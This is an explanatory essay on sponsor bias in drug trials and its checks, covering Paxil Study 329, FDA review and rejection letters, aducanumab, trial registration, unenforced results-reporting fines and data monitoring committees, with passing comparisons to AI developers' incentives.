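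But the relabeling required judgment, and the protocol had not specified a coding dictionary. Two of the seven reanalysts also had interests of their own, which Le Noury and colleagues disclosed. David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK in lawsuits over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jon Jureidini to analyze documents for a class action about Study 329. The finding that the drug did not work is harder to dispute, because the reanalysis followed GSK's own protocol and GSK had approved the reanalysis plan in advance.

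According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company wrote every draft of the 2001 article, with limited input from the named authors, and the article thanked her for "editorial assistance." Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that the authors deny it was ghostwritten. GSK has maintained that the article reflects the authors' "honestly-held views."

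The FDA never approved Paxil for patients under 18, but doctors could still prescribe it to them, and GSK sent the article to doctors who did. The US Department of Justice alleged that the article was misleading and that GSK had helped prepare, publish and distribute it. In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle this and other charges. The journal attached a warning to the article only in September 2025, shortly after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 because the lawyer lacked standing. The journal, which had published the article 25 years earlier, was still reviewing it at that point.

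Slanted wording is harder to measure across many trials. Hughes and colleagues used language models to rate the tone of trial conclusions, and the models rated 35% of the industry-funded trials as strongly positive, compared with 25% of the others. But the industry-funded trials also had more positive results to describe, so this is weak evidence of spin. Cochrane provides more direct evidence, having found that conclusions matched the data less often in company-funded studies than in others.

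A similar recent dispute concerns a trial of the antidepressant Auvelity. Psychiatric Times' *Positive results for dextromethorphan bupropion ASCEND phase 2 clinical trial* relayed the published results. Depression scores fell by 13.7 points on the drug and 8.8 points on bupropion, one of its two ingredients, a difference with a p-value below 0.001. In November 2026 the physician Kevin Kennedy argued in *The FDA considered the key Auvelity trial negative* that the agency had judged the trial a failure. He says he spent more than 200 hours on FDA files, trial documents and legal filings.

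In a separate letter, the FDA objected to a print advertisement suggesting that Auvelity restores the ability to feel pleasure. The small print included a disclaimer that the result "could have occurred at random" because nobody had planned that analysis at the start. The FDA said that the disclaimer, though accurate, did not correct the ad's misleading impression.

### What registry p-values show

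The economists Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) offer some evidence in the companies' favor in *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results across phases*. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until its p-value falls below 0.05. If many sponsors did this, one would expect too many results just below 0.05 and too few just above it. The economists found no such excess just below 0.05 among the main outcomes of phase 2 and phase 3 drug trials on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US government's public registry.

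In phase 3 trials run by smaller companies, the number of results did jump at the threshold for statistical significance. Significant results were also more common in phase 3 than in phase 2. Companies drop many weak drugs after phase 2, and this selection explained almost all of the increase for large companies but only part of it for smaller ones. The unexplained part could be a sign of manipulation as the stakes rise.

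So large companies do not seem to routinely nudge their main registered result past the significance threshold. That is evidence against crude manipulation of the analysis, but it is weak evidence about the other ways a sponsor's interest can affect results. A trial with a weak comparator or an easy endpoint can honestly produce a p-value far below 0.05, while the economists were looking close to 0.05. A company that wants to find no difference, as an AI developer testing for uplift may, has no reason to cross the threshold. The method also cannot detect results that a sponsor never posted, or a journal article that differs from the registry entry. If the sponsors of Turner's eleven misleading articles had posted their failed endpoints accurately on a registry, their trials would have passed this test.

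## How does the FDA check evidence that the company produced?

The best evidence on missing trials and switched endpoints came from FDA files, which exist because two disasters led Congress to make companies hand over their data. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it, but they could start selling it if the FDA did not object in time. Later, thalidomide, a sedative sold mostly outside the United States, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress amended the act so that companies also needed "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and had to wait for the FDA's approval.

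Both laws left the testing to the company, and the FDA checks the company's work at several points. Each check prevents some ways of slanting the evidence but not others.

### An application's path through the agency

Before a company first tests a new pill for high blood pressure in people, the FDA has 30 days to review the planned trial and can block it if it would put volunteers at unreasonable risk. The FDA can also stop a later-stage trial whose design clearly can't answer the company's question, but it can't make the company study a different question. Companies can run trials abroad without this review and still submit the results, as long as the trials meet certain standards and the FDA can inspect them.

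After phase 2, the company usually meets with FDA staff to discuss the large trials. It can ask for a special protocol assessment, in which the agency reviews each trial's endpoint, size and planned analysis, normally within 45 days. An agreement largely binds the FDA unless a serious scientific problem turns up. Even without an agreement, reviewers have the plan on file, so they will probably notice if the company switches endpoints. But the company still mostly chooses the comparator. A new blood pressure pill usually only has to beat a placebo, and the FDA accepts a fall in blood pressure as evidence of benefit. The company does not have to show that the pill prevents strokes or works better than older drugs.

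If phase 3 goes well, the company applies for approval. It submits reports on its trials, including the failures, along with data on each patient. Publication bias therefore has much less effect on FDA reviewers than on doctors who rely on journals. However, the agency has generally asked for two successful trials without fixing a limit on the number of failures. A useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of producing a statistically significant benefit in any one trial, so it would succeed in two out of two only about once in 1,600 attempts. If the company runs seven trials, the chance of at least two successes is

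1 − 0.975⁷ − 7 × 0.025 × 0.975⁶ ≈ 0.012

or about 1 in 80. The antidepressant vilazodone had two positive trials and five negative ones. Reviewers do weigh the failures, but a company with enough money can improve its odds by running more trials.

FDA statisticians then rerun the planned analysis on the patient data and check whether the result holds under other reasonable methods, such as a different treatment of dropouts. Physicians read the records of patients who died or left the trial. Because of these checks, a company gains little by picking the more flattering of two methods, as the makers of desvenlafaxine did in their journal article. Mislabeled side effects are harder to catch because they are already labeled when the FDA receives the data. After concerns about Paxil and similar drugs in children, the FDA asked suicide researchers at Columbia University to reclassify events from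 the companies' trials without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Across the 24 pooled trials, about 4% of young patients on antidepressants had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2% on a placebo. The FDA ordered its strongest type of warning in 2004, years after companies had run many of the trials.

Inspectors also visit some of the clinics and compare patients' medical records with what the company submitted. This can expose invented data, which reanalysis would not reliably find. In a large trial of the antibiotic Ketek, investigators discovered that the doctor who had enrolled the most patients had committed fraud, and she went to prison. FDA managers still presented the trial to outside advisers in 2003 without mentioning the problem, on the grounds that a criminal investigation was under way. In 2007, the health department's inspector general estimated that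 the FDA had inspected only about 1% of trial sites.

The company must disclose certain financial ties between itself and the doctors who ran its trials (the investigators), such as large consulting fees, stock, or pay that depends on the result. Reviewers can then look more closely at the data from those doctors' patients. The rule mostly requires disclosure and does not ban the ties, and it does not address the company's own financial interest. In 2009, the inspector general found that only 1% of investigators had disclosed a financial interest, and that the FDA had no complete list of investigators to check the disclosures against.

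For difficult decisions, the FDA may call an advisory committee of outside experts, who question the company and the agency's staff in public and then vote. This makes it harder for either side to hide a weak argument. But the agency chooses whether to hold a meeting and what to ask the committee, and it doesn't have to follow the vote.

Finally, senior officials either approve the drug or send a complete response letter, which tells the sponsor why the FDA cannot approve the application as it stands. They can overrule the staff who reviewed the data. The FDA publishes much of the review of an approved drug, and Turner's group relied on such documents. The agency has usually kept its reasons for rejecting a drug secret.

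After approval, the company must pass reports of side effects to the FDA, which since 2007 has also been able to require further studies and label changes. These powers help with rare harms that a trial of 3,000 people would miss, but they work less well when a drug causes more cases of something already common. A few extra heart attacks among older patients won't stand out in voluntary reports, and the danger of the painkiller Vioxx became undeniable only when a randomized trial showed it five years after approval.

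### What companies leave out of their announcements

A rejection shows what the FDA found in the evidence that the company did not find, or did not mention. In *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), Peter Lurie, then an FDA associate commissioner, and five agency colleagues used their access to the secret letters to check companies' public statements. They took all 61 applications that first received a complete response letter from the FDA's drug center between August 2008 and June 2013. They split each letter into separate statements about problems, 687 in total, and searched for the company's press release. They then checked whether the release covered the same issues. Gaffney (2015), in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*, quotes the main results:

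| What the FDA wrote | Number | Also in the company's press release |
|---|---|---|
| Any reason for not approving the drug | 687 statements | 93 (14%) |
| Problem with efficacy | 191 statements | 30 (16%) |
| Problem with safety | 150 statements | 22 (15%) |
| Call for a new trial of safety or efficacy | 32 letters | 19 (59%) |
| Higher death rate among treated patients | 7 letters | 1 (14%) |

The companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 rejection letters, and another 13 releases matched nothing in the letter. Most of the letters (87%) cited deficiencies in safety, efficacy or both, according to *FDA releases denial letters for unapproved drugs, a step toward transparency* by the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group that Lurie now leads.

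The lawyers Karst and Torrente (2015), in *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions*, called the statistics "largely uninformative." The study did not measure which of the 687 reasons mattered, so a minor request counted as much as a failed trial. They also suspected that the agency wanted to build a case for publishing the letters, and the study did discuss policy options for doing so. Their criticism of the 14% figure is fair, since a company can reasonably leave many small points out of a press release, but it doesn't apply to the last two rows of the table. Companies left out 13 of the 32 requests for a new trial and six of the seven findings that more people died on the drug, which an investor, a doctor or a patient would want to know about.

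Lurie's data cover what companies' press releases left out of the FDA's rejection letters. The FDA later made a stronger claim than the study did, writing that companies "often misrepresent" why it rejected their drugs. In a passage that Karst and Torrente quote, Lurie called the press releases "incomplete substitutes" for the letters.

Companies disclose even less when the FDA turns an application away before reviewing it. The agency has 60 days to decide whether an application is complete enough to review, and it sends a refuse-to-file letter if it isn't. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 of these letters. Companies had publicly disclosed receiving 16 of them, and had disclosed 35 (5%) of the 644 reasons the FDA gave for refusing. Most of the reasons concerned scientific deficiencies, so disclosing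 them would have informed outsiders about the drugs. FDA staff did this study too, because only they could see all the letters.

### The attempt to publish the letters

An FDA task force proposed in 2010 that the agency publish its rejection letters when it sent them. Companies objected that the letters contained confidential business information. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA from 2017 to 2019, later said the agency hadn't done this because removing trade secrets from the letters would have taken too many staff. *An Incomplete Response*, a Life Science Leader column by the president of the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, argues that this problem is still unsolved.

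In July 2025 the FDA, under Commissioner Marty Makary, published more than 200 complete response letters in a public database. All of them concerned drugs the agency had since approved, and most were already public in the approval files (Eglovitch 2025, *FDA publishes 200 complete response letters in transparency effort*). The larger change came in September, when the FDA published 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new ones promptly.

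On April 20, 2026, the law firm Covington & Burling petitioned the FDA on behalf of an unnamed drug company to challenge the publication of letters for unapproved drugs. According to Dickos and Butler (2026) in *CRL Release Update*, the petition called the practice unlawful and asked that companies at least get advance notice and a chance to object. The firm had counted 127 such letters in the database, at least 36 of which revealed applications that nobody had publicly acknowledged. It also complained that the FDA had left substantive deficiencies visible in almost half of the letters, and that competitors could learn from them for free. Those details are much of what makes the letters useful, because another company that learns why a trial design failed can avoid repeating it on patients.

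The FDA "temporarily paused" publication in April, a health department spokesperson later confirmed to Fierce Biotech. On July 10, days after that confirmation, the agency posted 14 more letters, Fierce Biotech reported. It also planned a rule that would end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* (Eglovitch, 2026) gives October 2026 as the target for proposing the rule, though agencies often miss such dates, sometimes by years.

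In October the FDA's plan for the coming year, *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), still promoted the policy of releasing complete response letters. But the releases seemed to have stopped again by November 12, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

Publication may have changed how companies behave while it lasted. Stock analysts told the trade outlet BioSpace, in *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*, that companies had begun to give more detail about rejections. Disc Medicine, for example, published its own letter when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug. This is the analysts' impression, and one of them said she had not seen a formal study. Repeating Lurie's comparison with the letters from 2025 and 2026 would be a much better test.

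Europe has a workable way to settle the dispute over redaction. *Experts propose suggestions to improve transparency of FDA complete response letters* (Craven, 2026) describes how the European Medicines Agency usually publishes an assessment even when it refuses a drug or the company withdraws it. The company proposes what to black out and must justify each item, and the agency decides. This also shifts some of the work that worried Gottlieb to the company.

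### Does industry money buy approvals?

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA to review their products. An application with clinical data now costs more than $4 million, and industry fees cover about two-thirds of the agency's drug review budget. In return, the FDA promises to finish a standard review normally within ten months and a priority review within six, counted from the end of an initial 60-day period. The program runs for five years at a time, and Congress must next renew it by the end of September 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates the terms with the industry.

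Drug companies pay fees that fund the FDA's staff, but the fees are not tied to approval. A company pays when it applies, and the FDA keeps the money if it rejects the drug. Companies also pay annual fees on approved products, but the law sets the program's total and the agency adjusts its rates to reach it, so approving one more drug brings in no extra money. If the fees make the agency more lenient, they would have to do so less directly, perhaps through the negotiations over the next program or through the deadlines.

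In 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues found that drugs approved in the last two months before a review deadline were more likely than others to run into serious safety problems later, perhaps because reviewers rushed to finish. FDA staff disputed the data, and Carpenter's team corrected some errors, but a fuller analysis in 2012 again found more safety problems among these drugs. Because the finding concerns haste, taxpayer-funded reviewers with the same deadlines might do no better.

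Slow reviews also lead to deaths. Before the fees, the FDA often took two years or more to decide on a drug, and patients with AIDS had good reason to resent the wait. If a drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, delaying it by eight months leads to 800 deaths. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster reviews under the fee program had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons had taken no more than 56,000. They did not count harm from drugs that stayed on the market but worked poorly or caused undetected damage, so the balance is less clear than it looks from these figures. Even so, their findings are a serious argument against judging a regulator only by the bad drugs it approves.

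### When the reviewer changed the question

The approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, is the standard example of the FDA accepting a weak application. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials with the same design and stopped both in March 2019, after an analysis of interim results predicted that they would fail. When more data came in, one trial showed that patients on the high dose had declined 22% less than those on a placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit.

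FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on what to do next and wrote a joint briefing document with the company for the advisory committee. The FDA's statistical reviewer disagreed with the agency's favorable view of the evidence. In November 2020 the committee considered whether the successful trial could count as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and none voted yes.

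The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on the new argument that the drug clearly removed amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brain, and that this was reasonably likely to help patients. That was enough for a route called accelerated approval, provided Biogen later ran a trial to confirm the benefit. The agency had not asked the committee to vote on this argument, and three members resigned. The FDA had done something close to outcome switching, although openly and legally.

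Congressional investigators concluded in 2022 that the process was "rife with irregularities." FDA officials argued that patients had few options and that close contact with a company is normal for a serious disease. Later evidence gave the agency some support, because a related drug, lecanemab, removed plaques and modestly slowed decline in a large trial. That doesn't show aducanumab works, and Biogen gave up the drug in 2024. The case also shows the value of the other checks, since the public could see the statistician's objections and the committee's vote, and Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, restricted coverage largely to patients in trials.

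### Fewer staff and faster reviews

More recent pressure on the FDA has come at least as much from the government as from the industry. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs. It said this would not affect drug reviewers, but reviews also depend on inspectors, lawyers and support staff, and many other people left. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, reports that the agency was still short of staff in November 2026 and that drug companies were feeling the effects. A shortage can hurt sponsors by delaying a good drug, or help them by letting a problem in a weak one go unnoticed.

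Three months after the announcement, Makary launched a program that aimed to review selected drugs in one to two months instead of ten to twelve. To qualify, a drug had to serve a national priority such as affordability or domestic manufacturing. Review staff made their own recommendation, which a council then discussed with senior officials. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that 22 drugs received vouchers for the faster review and that the FDA had approved 12 of them by November 2026. Several reached the market at least eight months sooner.

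Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the voucher program's timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers," according to *DIA*, a conference report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. Some of the vouchers went to companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices, which raised concerns about favoritism. In the program's defense, the legal standard for approval stayed the same, and the FDA rejected Disc Medicine's drug after a shortened review. But one rejection is not much evidence, and the approved drugs have not been on sale long enough to judge their safety. Reuters reported in November that the FDA had quietly shelved the program, but the health department denied it.

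Makary also wanted the FDA to require less evidence. In early 2026, he and a senior colleague announced in a medical journal that the default would become one well-controlled trial with supporting evidence, instead of two trials. The law had allowed this since 1997, and the FDA had already been moving in that direction. *Assessment of Clinical Trials Supporting US Food and Drug Administration Approval* found that about 80% of approvals in 1995–1997 rested on at least two main trials, but only a little over half did in 2015–2017.

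If the FDA demands a p-value of 0.00125 from a single trial, that trial protects against chance about as well as two trials that each reach the usual 0.05 threshold. But a second trial with different clinics and investigators also guards against fraud, errors and lucky choices of patients in the first, which a small p-value can't do. By July 2026 Makary's temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, was retreating from some of these announcements, according to the title of RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*, so it is unclear how firm the one-trial default is.

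The FDA has not had a permanent head since Makary resigned in May 2026. Trump withdrew his nomination of Heidi Overton in November, and on November 30 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., named Sara Brenner acting commissioner. Diamantas's resignation took effect on December 4 (Bascom and Cooper, 2026, *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*). Brenner is a physician and was previously the agency's second-ranking official. She helped oversee the voucher program, and in April 2025 she told vaccine officials to delay a widely expected decision on Novavax's COVID-19 shot (ABC News, 2026, *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis*). The FDA approved the shot a month later with unusual restrictions. Acting heads can typically serve for about seven months. With Democrats taking control of the Senate in January, some analysts say the agency may not get a permanent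 commissioner before Trump leaves office (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*).

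## Does registering trials in advance reduce the bias?

FDA reviewers can catch a switched endpoint because they have the trial's plan on file, but a doctor reading a journal can't see that file. Trial registration, which means entering the plan in a public database before the first participant enrolls, lets anyone compare the plan with the published results. It probably reduces bias, though the evidence is weaker than is often assumed. Sponsors also break the rules often and have faced little penalty so far.

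### What a registry entry shows

An entry on ClinicalTrials.gov gives a trial's purpose, design, locations, eligibility rules, and main (primary) and secondary endpoints. The entry for the blood pressure pill might list 600 adults, each taking either the pill or a placebo, and a primary endpoint of the average fall in pressure after twelve weeks. The registry keeps every version of an entry, with its date. If the company later changes twelve weeks to six, readers can see the original endpoint and the date of the change.

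If the pill fails and the company publishes nothing, the registry entry stays online without results, so anyone who reviews the evidence can see that a trial is missing. If the company instead publishes an article about a different endpoint, a reader can see the change by comparing the article with the entry. Turner's group needed FDA files to find both problems in the antidepressant trials.

Registration does much less about a trial's design. The registry entry will usually show a weak comparator, but no registration rule forbids one. The entry may also not specify how the company will handle patients who drop out. Current US rules require sponsors to post the full protocol and analysis plan, but only when they post the results. Readers of Study 329 could not have learned from any registry entry that staff had filed suicidal behavior under milder headings.

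### The journals' rule and the law

Congress ordered the creation of ClinicalTrials.gov in 1997, at first for trials of treatments for serious or life-threatening diseases, and the registry opened in 2000. Registration became common only after medical journals required it. In 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose members run several of the leading journals, announced that they would publish a trial only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. The rule covered trials that began on or after July 1, 2005, and researchers with older trials had until September 13 to register them. The number of entries in the registry rose 73% in less than five months, from 13,153 in May 2005 to 22,714 in October.

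Two years later, Congress made registration a legal duty for most trials of FDA-regulated products after phase 1, if they have a link to the United States. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) explains the details, which the government set out in a 2016 regulation. The law lets sponsors register up to 21 days after the first participant enrolls, which is slightly looser than the journals' rule. But it also requires sponsors to report results, which the journals' rule did not. Results are generally due within a year of the trial's primary completion, the date on which researchers collect the last data for the primary endpoint. As Foley & Lardner's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* notes, this applies whether or not the FDA ever approves the product.

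A company still seeking approval can delay its results by up to two more years. If the last patient in the blood pressure trial had a final reading in March 2027, doctors might not see the results until March 2030. Sponsors can also ask for more time for "good cause," such as a natural disaster, or for a waiver in extraordinary circumstances, including for national security.

*Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, an online tracker from the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute, dates the law's practical start to trials with results due after January 2018, more than ten years after Congress passed it.

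### Did the bias shrink?

Oostrom's study of psychiatric drug trials offers the most direct evidence, because it measures the sponsorship effect before and after the journals' registration rule. In trials published up to 2005, a drug did 0.22 standard deviations better when its maker had sponsored the trial. Oostrom estimated that this advantage was 0.155 smaller in later trials, leaving about 0.07. The drop is statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.02 to 0.29. She also found that the effect was 0.19 in unregistered trials and disappeared in registered ones. However, only about 12% of her sample had a registry number, and this difference is not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

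The timing fits the journals' rule, but other things changed too. Oostrom points out that researchers were generally becoming more open, and that the effect kept shrinking after Congress passed the 2007 law. She also sorted trials by publication date, which was typically four years after registration, so many trials published soon after 2005 must have begun before the rule. Comparing registered with unregistered trials doesn't separate the rule from other changes over time, since the registered ones came about ten years later on average.

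So large a drop is also hard to explain by registration. Oostrom attributes most of the sponsorship effect to unfavorable trials that companies never published, yet most of the antidepressant trials registered in the years after the rule were still missing from her data. Registration might have discouraged companies from switching endpoints, but she used the same standard outcome for antidepressant trials throughout, which should already have removed much of that problem. Companies could plausibly have published more of their unfavorable trials once outsiders could see which ones were missing, but she could not test this separately.

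A larger change occurred in heart medicine. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (2015), Kaplan and Irvin examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements, all funded mainly by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary endpoint, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 on. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

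Chance is unlikely to explain a drop this large (p = 0.0005). Missing trials are also an unlikely explanation, because researchers publish nearly all of the institute's large trials. The comparisons didn't get obviously harder either, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo. The best sign that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, almost half of the later trials could have looked like successes, not far below the earlier 57%.

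However, most of these trials were registered late. Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as registered if the entry came before the article, even if patients had enrolled years earlier. According to their tables, 18 of the 25 later trials were funded before the registry opened in 2000, so researchers had planned them without it. Registering partway through can still stop researchers from switching endpoints at the end, but the journals later demanded a stronger safeguard.

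The earlier trials also had easier endpoints, but this explains little of the drop. Sixteen of the 30 earlier trials measured something intermediate, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with 4 of the 25 later ones. Among the trials that counted events such as deaths, strokes and heart attacks, 7 of the 14 earlier ones found a benefit, compared with only 1 of the 21 later ones.

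The choice of treatments is a bigger problem. Eight of the later trials tested hormones, vitamins or omega-3 fatty acids, which may have been less likely to work than the drugs of the 1980s. Routine heart care had also improved, so a new treatment had less to add. The institute had also taken a direct role in nearly 80% of the later trials. Kaplan and Irvin accept that they can't show that registration caused the change, and they warn that their results may not apply to company trials. Even if registration caused it, that would show that researchers in general had been choosing favorable outcomes, which is a different problem from a company's interest in its own drug.

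### When nobody compares the entry with the article

Registering an endpoint stops researchers from switching it only if somebody compares the registered endpoint with the published article. Journal editors are well placed to do this, since they see the article first and can refuse to print it. In late 2015 a team at Oxford checked whether editors did, using all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019, *COMPare*). For each trial, the team looked for a protocol from before the trial began and, if they couldn't find one, used the last registry entry from before the start. They then searched the article for every planned outcome and for any new ones.

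The team accepted any change that the article disclosed, because researchers sometimes have good reasons to change an endpoint. If they found undisclosed changes, they sent the journal a short correction letter for publication.

| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
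| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) needed a letter. An undisclosed change to a minor outcome was enough to require one, so that figure makes the problem look worse than it is. The articles correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes but only 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without identifying them as new, more than five per trial. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the changes made the treatments look better. They cite an earlier review, in which the studies that had checked this found that switching favored significant results in about half of the trials.

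The journals' reactions are harder to excuse, since all five endorsed a reporting guideline that requires authors to disclose such changes. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Editors at the *New England Journal* told the team that they used their own judgment about which outcomes to report, and editors at *Annals* suggested that switching was acceptable if it didn't affect a study's main results. *The Lancet* published most of the letters it received, but took 150 days on average. However, the *New England Journal*'s articles had by far the best record on primary outcomes, so its editors may have been catching the most serious problems before publication.

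These figures are more than ten years old, and the journals may have improved. The registry made the switching visible, but the team needed between one and seven hours to check each trial. Few doctors will spend that long before deciding whether to prescribe a drug, though it is little work for a journal.

### Missing results and unused fines

On March 30, 2026, the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack required results. Two weeks later, the FDA (2026) announced that it had found no results for 29.6% of the studies that were very likely subject to the reporting requirement. In some cases, the sponsor may have submitted results that had not yet passed the registry's quality check. CenterWatch's *FDA Notice Threatens Second Sponsor with Heavy Fines for Failure to Report* described a similar gap in 2021, when the Oxford tracker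 found results missing for 2,775 of 10,980 trials, or about a quarter. Because the two counts used different methods, we can't tell from them whether compliance has worsened, but there is no sign in them that it has improved.

Makary, then the commissioner, accused companies of "suppressing unfavorable clinical trial results." Wicks and Clissold (2026), who are lawyers in the field, write in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t* that in their experience most lapses result from missed deadlines, staff turnover or confusion over who was responsible, and that sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. The FDA's count cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody outside the companies knows what the missing results are.

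One of the FDA's cases fits the lawyers' account. In March 2026 the FDA wrote to the Canadian company Duchesnay about a trial of the morning-sickness drug Diclegis in pregnant teenagers. Duchesnay had been entering results as recently as June 2022 but had never finished submitting them. That looks more like neglect than concealment, though doctors who treat pregnant teenagers still lack the results.

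Enforcement begins with a preliminary letter that gives the sponsor 30 days to respond. If the FDA then decides that the sponsor has broken the law, it can send a formal notice of noncompliance. The law allows a fine of up to $10,000 for all the violations in one proceeding, and up to $10,000 more for each day that the problem continues beyond 30 days after the formal notice. (The actual limits are higher because the government adjusts them for inflation.) At the original rates, a sponsor that held out for a year after that deadline could owe

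$10,000 + 365 × $10,000 = $3.66 million

or about a tenth of the $35 million that Oostrom gives as the average cost of a late-stage trial. That would hurt a university or a small company, but a large company with a valuable drug might consider it affordable. A sponsor can also avoid the daily fine entirely by waiting for the formal notice and then posting the results within 30 days.

The FDA rarely sends a formal notice. Between 2013 and April 2026 it sent 232 preliminary letters but only eight formal notices, the first in 2021. In July 2026, the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* list of notices still had eight entries and showed no fines. The Oxford team calculated in 2021 that the government could have imposed $22.5 billion in fines, but it could have collected that much only if it had sent formal notices promptly. Morgan Lewis' *ClinicalTrials.gov recent action may signal increased attention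 from FDA on trial data* (2025) describes a case in which the FDA first wrote to an organization in September 2023. It sent the formal notice about 15 months later, after "extensive" correspondence, because the results were still missing.

The lack of fines is partly a deliberate choice. The advocacy group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary letters and start fining sponsors. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting* reports that the agency agreed to publish the letters but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion over enforcement. There is a case for restraint, since many late sponsors post their results once reminded, and legal proceedings would take up staff that the FDA is short of. But reminders work better if sponsors think a penalty may follow.

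There has been a little more enforcement since the March messages. In October 2026 the FDA sent noncompliance letters to Duchesnay and another company, Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). Even if both count as formal notices, the FDA has issued about ten in five and a half years, while the March messages alone covered more than 3,000 trials.

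Companies do report results when the FDA has more leverage over them. When the FDA approves a drug, it often requires further studies or gets the company to commit to them. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* reports that companies completed these studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs it covers and published the great majority of the results. Those companies had an approved drug to protect, and the FDA knew which studies to expect.

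The journals' rule worked quickly for a similar reason. Journals can refuse an article that a company or professor badly wants to publish, even though they can't fine anyone. A sponsor must also decide whether to register a trial before it knows the result, so it has to register even the trials that will fail if it wants to be able to publish the successes. But a sponsor that doesn't want to publish a failed trial has no need for a journal, just as an AI developer doesn't need one to release a model. Only a legal penalty can then force the sponsor to report the results, and one large fine would probably get more trials reported than another 2,200 reminders.

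## What does a data monitoring committee do, and how independent is it?

Registration fixes a trial's plan before it starts, and the FDA reviews the data after it ends. While the trial runs, which may take years, somebody has to check whether the drug is hurting people.

The doctors treating patients in a trial usually can't tell whether the drug is causing harm. Suppose a company tests its blood pressure pill on 6,000 older adults at 100 clinics and counts strokes. After a year, 45 patients on the pill have had a stroke, compared with 25 on the placebo. The average clinic has seen less than one stroke, and nobody there knows who is taking the pill, so only someone who can compare the two groups would notice the problem.

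The company could do this itself, but then it would know how its trial was going. If the pill was narrowly ahead, the company could stop early and declare success. If the pill was behind, it could change the endpoint or keep enrolling patients until the results improved. Even a change made for good reasons would look suspicious.

The usual solution is a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who see a trial's results by treatment group as they accumulate and advise the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial. Government advisers proposed such committees for large heart trials in 1967 because they did not expect a trial's designers to judge its early results objectively. Drug companies began to use them more often in the 1990s, according to the FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft of new advice to sponsors.

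### How a committee works

The committee follows a charter, which either the company or the committee may write, as long as the other agrees. The charter sets out when the members meet, who may attend, what data they see, and how strong the evidence must be before they recommend stopping the trial. Ideally, everyone agrees on it before the first patient enrolls.

A committee can have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialize in the disease, and at least one is a statistician. A second statistician, who is not a member, prepares the confidential reports. The FDA prefers this person to be independent of the company too, since anyone who compiles the results by group knows which treatment is ahead. The FDA treats such data as unblinded even if the groups are labeled only A and B.

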